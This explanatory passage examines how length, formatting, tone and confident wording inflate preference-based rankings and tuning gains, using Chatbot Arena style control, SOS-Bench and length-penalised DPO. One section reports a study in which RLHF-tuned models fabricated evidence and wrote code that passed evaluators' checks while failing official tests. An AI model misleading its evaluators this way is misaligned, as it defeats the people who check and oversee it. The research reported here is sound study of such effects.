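Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes, and in August 2024 its operators tried to measure how much those votes favour long, well-formatted answers. They added length and formatting to the regression behind the ranking and published a second ranking, which estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. The method resembles AlpacaEval's length correction, but it uses human judges, controls for formatting as well as length, and compares models with one another instead of with a single baseline.

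### How Arena ranks models

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names the voter already knows don't count towards the ranking. LMSYS, a research group, launched the site in 2023. The site has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

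Visitors write their own prompts. In mid-2025, LMArena (2025) classed about a third of them as hard, and slightly more than half were in English.

The site turns the votes into one Bradley-Terry score per model, on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Models whose scores are too close to tell apart can share a rank.

### Adding style to the regression

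Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, adds a second group of terms:

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top Z)}}$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the left and right models, $Z$ is a list of style differences between their answers, and $\gamma$ holds one coefficient for each difference. Without the $\gamma^\top Z$ term, the regression gives the ordinary ranking. With it, the regression estimates strengths and style coefficients together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

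The first version had four style features: the number of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature $f$, the regression uses the relative difference between the two answers:

$$Z_f = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

If the left answer has 500 tokens and the right one 300, the fraction is 200/800, or 0.25. Dividing by the sum makes a fixed gap count for more between short answers. A 20-token gap gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

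The post doesn't define "normalize", but it most likely means dividing each fraction by its standard deviation, since the coefficients are comparable across features only if the features share a scale. If so, a coefficient is the change in the log odds of winning when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on that feature.

As in OpenAI's summarisation regression, the coefficients come from variation between votes, and all models share one length coefficient.

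### What length and formatting are worth in votes

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The length coefficient in the first row, 0.249, means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 1.28 times the odds of winning. If the two models are equally strong, the longer answer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%, or to 62% if it is two standard deviations longer. At equal length, an answer that leads by one standard deviation on lists, headers and bold text together wins only 52% of the time. LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the formatting effects second-order.

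The length effect of 0.249 equals 43 points on the Elo scale, which is large relative to the gaps near the top of the table. In an example ranking included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the first and tenth models are 63 points apart. That ranking uses votes from April to July 2025 without style control.

The formatting coefficients grow roughly two- to fourfold when the regression leaves out length. Answers with many lists and headers also tend to be long, so a regression without length overstates the effect of formatting by attributing some of length's effect to it. Leaving out formatting raises the length coefficient only slightly, from 0.249 to 0.267.

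The voters' preferences have also held fairly steady. The length coefficient was 0.238 in a new fit in April 2025, and LMArena found the style coefficients "fairly stable" over the next three months.

### Rank changes in 2024

The table shows each model's overall rank under the different controls. The last column shows its rank on hard prompts before and after controlling for all four features.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts |
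|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Five of these models tied for sixth place on raw votes, but after the correction their ranks ranged from fourth to eighteenth. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell furthest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but in its table the model stays sixth overall and moves up one place on hard prompts. The model gained mostly relative to the models it had been tied with.

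LMSYS presented the correction partly as an answer to users who wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The corrected ranking fits those users' impressions better, but this is weak evidence for the correction, because the same impressions prompted it.

Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the regression controlled for length and eight when it controlled for formatting, although length has by far the larger coefficient. How far a model moves also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' in length or formatting, and Claude's were probably lightly formatted as well as short. Part of the eight-place rise may still be due to length, because the formatting coefficients capture some of length's effect when the regression omits length.

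### Tone and emoji

Length and Markdown (the markup that produces headers, bold text and lists) leave out much of what people mean by style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the subject was. The second column of coefficients comes from a regression that omits length and formatting.

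| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Emoji had almost no effect once the regression included tone. Enthusiastic answers gained votes and flat or dismissive ones lost them, but these effects were about as small as those of formatting. They shrank further when length and formatting were added, so cheerful answers also tend to be long or well formatted.

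Tone looks far more important in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Those figures aren't adjusted for answer length or for which model wrote each answer, so they mix the appeal of a warm tone with the strength of the models that use one.

Tone can be hard to separate from content. For example, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me". The prompt is a confounder because it influences both the tone of the answer and the vote. A harsh answer is also the correct response to that request, so it is misleading to call its harshness style.

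The extended control lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Grok-3 had already dropped under the older control, from a tie for first on raw votes to third, according to a copy of the early-2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face.

### A second leaderboard with human voters

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, opened a rival leaderboard in September 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a chat application in which users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally offers a comparison, and users who accept get their next answer from both the current model and another, with the names hidden. The voters were mostly casual users. About 60% voted three times or fewer, and coding made up only 12.4% of the prompts.

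These voters favoured long answers too. A model won 20% of the time when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival's and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Ties probably make up most of the remainder. Scale AI's regression has one term for whether a model was already in the conversation and three for style: the differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. The token term uses the plain difference, so 2,000 extra tokens count the same for a short answer as for a long one.

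| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on raw votes but fell to fourth with style control, almost entirely because of length, since the two Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 up four places. The o3 API often returned plain text, and Scale AI showed voters the raw output. Formatting is partly a confounder in the strict sense here, because the missing headers may be due as much to the API as to how OpenAI tuned the model.

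Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may see the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Controlling for loading time moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning makes answers better as well as slower, this control also removes some of the model's real advantage in quality.

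### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Simon Willison first reported that the released model had ranked second, then corrected himself.

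LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". With style control, that version dropped from second to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

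Style control therefore narrowed the thirty-place gap between the two versions by only three places. The comparison is rough, because score differences between neighbouring models are often tiny and The Decoder doesn't say whether the 32nd place included style control. Still, length, headers, bold text and lists seem to explain only a small part of what voters liked about the experimental version.

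The rest could come from better content, or from traits that the four features miss, such as a chatty and enthusiastic tone. The experimental version was among the models that fell most visibly under the sentiment regression, which gives some support to the second explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap tone would explain.

Both versions were finished chat models, so the episode isn't direct evidence about the step from a supervised model to a tuned one. It does suggest that tuning for votes can greatly change a model's standing on the Arena, and that most of the change may remain after correcting for the obvious style features.

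LMArena tightened its rules afterwards. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer who enters a model before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Developers may still test several variants under code names before choosing one to release, and they may choose the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). On AlpacaEval, adding one sentence asking for detail changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 14 points.

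### Style control in 2026

Arena still maintains style control. The full leaderboard history that the Arena team released as a data set in 2026 includes text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but only one version of the web development, image and video rankings.

Style control doesn't automatically carry over from one task to another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the team found that style affected votes differently in search, where models answer with the help of web results, than in ordinary chat. The team made the Bradley-Terry ranking without style control the default for search while it studied the difference, which implies that the default elsewhere included style control.

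In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons midway. The team found two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, as it had for length.

In 2024, LMSYS said it was looking forward to randomised trials of length, Markdown and other features. The regression has since gained terms, but the trials don't seem to have followed. Such a trial could show each voter the same answer with or without its headers, chosen at random, so a difference in votes could only come from the headers. The changelog mentions no such trial up to October 2026. The original post, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang and now titled *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*,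 still lists the trials as future work on the company's site. Arena may have run some without publishing them, since the changelog covers changes to the leaderboards and not all of the company's research.

### When longer answers are better answers

LMSYS wanted those trials because its data are observational. It warns in its post that length may be positively correlated with substantive quality, for example on reasoning questions, where a model that works through the steps writes more and is more likely to be right. If voters reward the correct answer, the regression attributes part of that preference to length, and style control then lowers the model's score for showing its reasoning.

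Andy Liu (2026) used a regression to predict the winners of about 98,000 votes in LMArena's public data from 11 features of the text, including word count, formatting and rough scores for flattery and hedging. The regression did not include which models had written the answers. Given a random winner and a random loser, it ranks the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor, and the flattery score had no detectable effect.

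Stronger models may write longer answers, so Liu repeated the test on pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other. The figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent advantage of length in the full data therefore came from stronger models being wordier. Arena's regression is less prone to this error because it estimates each model's strength alongside the style coefficients.

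Liu concludes that between evenly matched models "formatting decides the winner". His numbers are too weak to support that, since 58.5% is only modestly better than guessing. Comparing evenly matched models also doesn't hold content fixed, because one model can still answer a given prompt well and the other badly, and the good answer may be longer because it covers more.

### The gap to a supervised model

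Style control compares the models on the leaderboard, nearly all of which have been preference-tuned, and shows how their ranking changes after adjusting for style. If preference tuning lengthens every model's answers by a similar amount, the relative differences in length stay small and the regression adjusts the scores little. Length could then account for a large part of preference tuning's gain over supervised tuning even if style control leaves the ranking unchanged.

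The early leaderboard included a few supervised models, such as Vicuna, which its developers trained on shared ChatGPT conversations. Comparing Vicuna with another developer's preference-tuned model would not isolate the effect of preference tuning. But Arena's rules let developers enter unreleased models under code names, so a company could enter both a supervised model and a preference-tuned version of it.

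Without such a pair, the length coefficient still allows a rough estimate. In the previous section, DPO lengthened the answers of a supervised Mistral 7B from 914 to 1,477 characters, a relative difference of 0.24. LMSYS doesn't give the standard deviation of this measure. If it is between 0.2 and 0.4, which is a guess, the longer answers add 0.15 to 0.29 to the tuned model's log odds of winning. Arena's voters would then choose it 54% to 57% of the time even if it were no better in any other way.

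DPO's raw gain for that model was 0.77 in log odds, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Based on these numbers, length would account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the gain, compared with 14% under AlpacaEval's own correction. These shares could be too high or too low, because human voters and GPT-4 Turbo may not value the rest of the improvement equally. They also include any benefit from useful content in the extra words.

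## Preference gains against checkable correctness

Length control and style control both start from judges' votes. When questions have known answers, researchers can instead count correct answers before and after preference tuning. If the tuned model wins many more comparisons but gets no more questions right, the extra wins must come from something other than accuracy.

### SOS-Bench

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, built a test collection called SOS-Bench for this purpose. It pools 19 existing tests, with 152,380 questions in all, into three groups:

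- World knowledge has 22,550 questions on academic subjects, maths and reasoning. More than half come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test.
- Instruction following has 740 questions, most of them from IFEval, which checks whether an answer meets explicit requirements in the prompt.
- Safety has 129,090 questions on toxic output, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, social bias and needless refusals.

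The team then ran DPO with preference pairs from UltraFeedback on three supervised models, each tuned on different data. The study centres on Llama 3 8B, and one of its recipes, UltraChat followed by UltraFeedback, is the one Meng and colleagues used for their supervised Llama 3. The table shows percentage scores before and after DPO on SOS-Bench and on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4.

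| Supervised data | Arena-Hard (AI judge) | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix, 330,000 examples | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie, 450,000 examples | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat, 200,000 examples | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO raised every model's AI-judge score and more than doubled two of them. World knowledge scores, which had stayed almost flat in Tülu 2, fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, with a margin of error of 0.5 on each score. The changes in instruction following were all smaller than its margin of error, about 3.5 points. Safety improved by about half a point in two models and by 5.0 points in the Magpie model, the only large checkable gain in the table.

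The UltraChat row is uncertain because an appendix reports different figures for the same model. There, the supervised model's Arena-Hard score is 4.4 instead of 9.2, and its safety score after DPO is 46.8, which is a fall instead of a small rise. If the supervised score is 4.4, DPO's gain on Arena-Hard would be 1.26 in log odds, close to the 1.15 and 1.14 of the other two models.

Formatting probably doesn't explain much of the drop in knowledge. Some of the tests accept only an exact match, so a wordier model may be marked wrong for wrapping its answer in extra words, but those tests supply only 8% of the knowledge questions.

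Feuer and colleagues also tried other preference methods on the UltraChat model. KTO and ORPO raised the judge's score least, to 10.6 and 11.5, and scored one or two points above the supervised model on instruction following. DPO and IPO raised it most, to 13.8 and 15.7, and scored two to three points below the supervised model. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that the methods with the highest judge scores also followed instructions best. ORPO was the only method that didn't lower world knowledge, but it lowered safety by nearly five points.

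### The supervised stage and the preference stage

Feuer and colleagues credit most of the checkable improvement to supervised tuning. All three SOS-Bench scores rose with the number of supervised examples, instruction following most of all, but Arena-Hard scores did not follow this pattern. Prompt variety also mattered. A model trained on 400,000 maths examples from MetaMath scored 3.3% on maths, compared with 13.8% for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct.

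This comparison favours the supervised stage. The three supervised sets hold between 200,000 and 450,000 examples, while the preference stage added only about 60,000 pairs from a single source. Bagel, one of the two strongest general-purpose models in the study, had also gone through a preference stage, so its lead over the specialists isn't evidence for supervised tuning alone. The study supports only the narrower claim that this common preference recipe produced a large gain with the judge but little or no gain in accuracy.

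The abstract goes further, claiming that AI judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. The paper's correlations come from eight leading models on public leaderboards and don't involve SOS-Bench. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with reference answers. The human votes on Chatbot Arena had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the same two. These correlations are moderate, and with eight models the 0.40 could easily reflect a true value near zero or above 0.8. The before-and-after scores in the table are better evidence because each pair of models differs only in the preference stage.

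### Which faults cost the most votes

Feuer and colleagues had the judge rate answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict, to see what it was rewarding. Across models, the correlation between the style rating and the overall verdict was 0.999, averaged over four AI judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness and only 0.11 for conciseness.

The 0.999 correlation is suspicious. The instructions defined good style as varied and conversational, without "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". But the top-scoring model's printed answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists and closes by wishing the user luck. The judge's style rating probably just reflected its overall rating. If so, the correlation doesn't show that style decided the verdict.

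A second experiment avoids this problem by editing the answers. The team changed one thing at a time in answers from the DPO version of the Magpie model and scored them again with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making their tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

The judge clearly gave more weight to tone than to a single false statement. How much of a mistake this is depends on the statement. The printed example is a page-long plan for building a chatbot. Its false version advises the user to leave the data inconsistent, but a reader could still use most of the rest. Compression also removed tips and explanations that some users want.

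*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used worse errors. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answers to 40 general questions, varying the length and adding deliberate factual or language errors, and the researchers corrected the versions by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions. The version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The table gives Elo ratings from four kinds of judge.

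| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct with poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Among crowd workers, halving a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 121 points, while filling it with false advice lowered it by 66. This gap implies that crowd workers would prefer the long answer with these major errors to the short correct one about 58% of the time. Experts penalised major errors heavily, but their ratings are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Major errors also lowered the ratings from both AI judges, but poor grammar lowered them further.

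Crowd workers and experts agreed with each other barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08), so a reward model trained on crowd votes would learn something quite different from one trained on expert votes.

Wu and Aji's short answers also contain less information, so the penalty for shortness isn't pure length bias. Newer tests change only the presentation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed five AI judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown. Four strongly preferred the Markdown, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

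With so few pairs, 57% could be chance, though it is consistent with the small formatting effects in the Arena regression. If AI judges value formatting this much more than people do, the formatting bonus that remains in a win rate after controlling for length is larger with an AI judge than with human voters.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) extends this design to research proposals. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, pairs versions of the same scientific idea written in different styles to measure how style changes AI judges' scores, rankings and shortlists.

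### Expressed confidence

Expressed confidence is also a style trait, in the sense that a writer can raise or lower it without changing the facts. Neither length control nor the Arena's formatting terms adjust for it. The Arena's later tone categories run from negative to positive, not from hesitant to certain.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's style affects how many errors people notice. They first had crowd workers rate 900 answers for overall quality, while a separate group checked each answer for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and statements that contradicted material in the prompt lowered it much less.

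They then gave five models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the errors again, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Overall, the crowd workers missed factual errors, more often in authoritative answers and less often in cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in the models' ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

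Hosking and colleagues' own marks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing, and they don't claim that the marks are strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so they left refusals out of the analysis. Still, the crowd and the researchers disagreed most where the wording was most confident, which is hard to explain unless confident wording makes errors harder to notice.

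Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Raters could be rewarding an assertive tone, or good answers could sound more assertive to them. If raters reward the tone, preference tuning should make models more assertive. The paper has one comparison that bears on this: at the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak evidence of how preference tuning changes a supervised model, because the two models differ in size, base and training data, and Command had itself been trained on preference scores.

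### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares supervised models with PPO-tuned versions of the same models on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes every official test.

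For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged whether individual answers were correct, with three minutes per question and ten per program. The models' accuracy barely changed after PPO, but the evaluators' approval rose in all three settings.

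Two of the published figures show where the extra approval came from. Every approved answer is either wrong or correct. An evaluator's error is either a wrong answer approved or a correct one rejected. If accuracy stays constant, a rise in wrong answers approved adds equally to both the approval rate and the error rate, while a rise in correct answers approved adds to approval and reduces errors by the same amount. So

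$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \Delta C = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

where $\Delta A$ is the change in the approval rate, $\Delta E$ the change in the error rate, and $\Delta W$ and $\Delta C$ the changes in the share of all answers that are wrong but approved and correct and approved. The last two columns of the table use this formula.

| Task and reward | Approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong answers approved (%) | $\Delta W$ (points) | $\Delta C$ (points) |
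|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

The approval rate for wrong answers covers only questions that both models got wrong, so that the two models are compared on the same questions. By the estimate in the last columns, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, and in two of the three settings all of it did. A one-point change in accuracy would shift the estimate by only half a point.

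The preference-tuned models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, the supervised model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while the tuned model's passed 27% of the official tests and all of the evaluator's.

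A regression on token counts and headers would leave much of this in the score, because it isn't length or formatting. The experiment therefore suggests that part of the measured gain doesn't come from better content, and that the usual corrections wouldn't remove it.

### A rerun with the full story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog. They found that the training setup cut the QuALITY stories to a few hundred tokens. In a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer held enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The supervised model chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

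Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena preference setting with Llama 3.1, which can read far longer texts. They prompted it to reason step by step and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. PPO then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the difference came from whether the full story was available.

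This is direct evidence that tuning on a reward model of human preferences can raise correctness. However, the supervised model started at chance, which Chandna and colleagues attribute to their limited effort on the supervised stage, so better supervised tuning might have delivered some of the 23-point gain.

The rerun also does not overturn all of the original result. It covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, partly because each run needed eight GPUs for about three days. In the programming task, the original setup cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain those models. Wen told them that omitting the story was deliberate and followed an earlier study in which human judges also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids for checking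 the arguments.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which PPO rewarded the correct answer itself. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the preference-based rewards. This control isn't preference tuning, since the reward is an answer key, but together with the rerun it suggests that accuracy improves when the reward depends on something the model can get right and the reward can measure. OpenAI's Reddit summaries came close to meeting this condition, but most AlpacaEval prompts do not.

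### What right-or-wrong tests leave out

A natural objection is that these tests measure the wrong thing. Developers use preference tuning to improve tone and clarity and to bring answers closer to what the user asked for. A multiple-choice chemistry question measures none of these, yet a judge has good reason to reject a sarcastic assistant.

The objection is partly right about SOS-Bench. Instruction following is the group closest to what preference tuning is meant to improve, but it has only 740 questions, so a real gain of two points would look like noise. No group tests clarity or tone. A flat score therefore doesn't mean that the judge's preference had no basis. The Magpie model's five-point safety gain suggests that DPO sometimes teaches behaviour that people want and that isn't knowledge.

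This argument is weaker against developers' claims. Feuer and colleagues point out that the abstracts of several papers that rely mainly on AI judges include claims of better reasoning, more accurate responses or less harm. A win rate can't establish these claims about substance.

Clarity can also be tested, at least indirectly, because clearer explanations should make it easier for people to recognise a correct answer. In Wen and colleagues' data, the estimated share of answers that were both correct and approved rose by one point in one setting, fell by nearly five in another and stayed level in the third. The tuned models were more convincing, but they did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Since the question-answering models mostly lacked the text they were arguing about, this result may reflect that setup more than preference tuning in general. The repaired version,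 where PPO did make the model more accurate, would be a better test, but it has no human ratings yet.

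## Training with the advantage of length removed

Length control and style control adjust the scores of models that have already learned to write long answers. A more direct test is to remove the advantage of length during preference tuning. If length explained the whole gain, a model tuned this way should do no better than the supervised model it started from.

### How DPO comes to favour length

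Singhal and colleagues traced PPO's long answers to reward models that gave longer answers higher scores. DPO has no separate reward model and learns only from a fixed set of pairs, so it was unclear whether it would have the same problem. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the Reddit summaries in OpenAI's 2020 study. The preferred answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 against 75.7 tokens in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries.

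After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Answers were longest with small values of $\beta$, which let the models move further from the supervised model.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$, which takes the place of a reward model's score. It had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the data set, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the tuned models wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO exploits length outside the range of its training data, where no preference pair can correct it. If so, balancing the lengths in the data, as Singhal and colleagues did for reward models, may not be enough to prevent this.

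Some of that correlation probably arises because the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. The average term is positive for text sampled from the tuned model, so longer answers tend to get a higher total even if training taught the model nothing about length.

### A length penalty inside DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, where $|y|$ is the length of answer $y$ in tokens. The best solution from the first section becomes

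$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \alpha|y|$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)\right)$$

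Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary DPO.

The last term accounts for the effect of length on the rater's choice, so the model learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won and more from pairs in which the shorter one did. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. The last term is then 0.5, and before any training the preferred answer's predicted chance of winning is already 62%. The pair's weight in the training update is therefore 0.38, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

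Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand instead of estimating how much the raters valued length. A value that is too small leaves some of the length advantage, and one that is too large penalizes long answers that were better. To compare lengths, they used 0.01 for dialogues and 0.05 for summaries. With these values, the tuned models still wrote slightly longer answers than the supervised ones, but no longer went far beyond the lengths in the data.

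### What remained after the penalty

GPT-4 compared the tuned models' answers with the preferred answers in the data set, on 256 prompts per task. The length penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The extra length of ordinary DPO's answers therefore led to few if any additional wins, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

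The paper's headline figure comes from comparing two DPO models that write answers of about the same length. One is regularised with a small $\beta$, and the other is an ordinary model with $\beta = 0.5$, which stays closer to the supervised model. The regularised model's win rate was higher by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. Since both models were trained with DPO, this difference does not measure the gain over supervised tuning. It shows that DPO can improve answers of a given length more if the penalty lets it move further from the supervised model without making its answers longer.

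In one training run on the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate peaked there, although the answers kept getting longer. With the length penalty, answer length hardly changed and the win rate rose steadily over two passes. The final model trained with the penalty had a higher win rate than the final ordinary one, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns the easy feature, length, and then fails to learn the harder ones.

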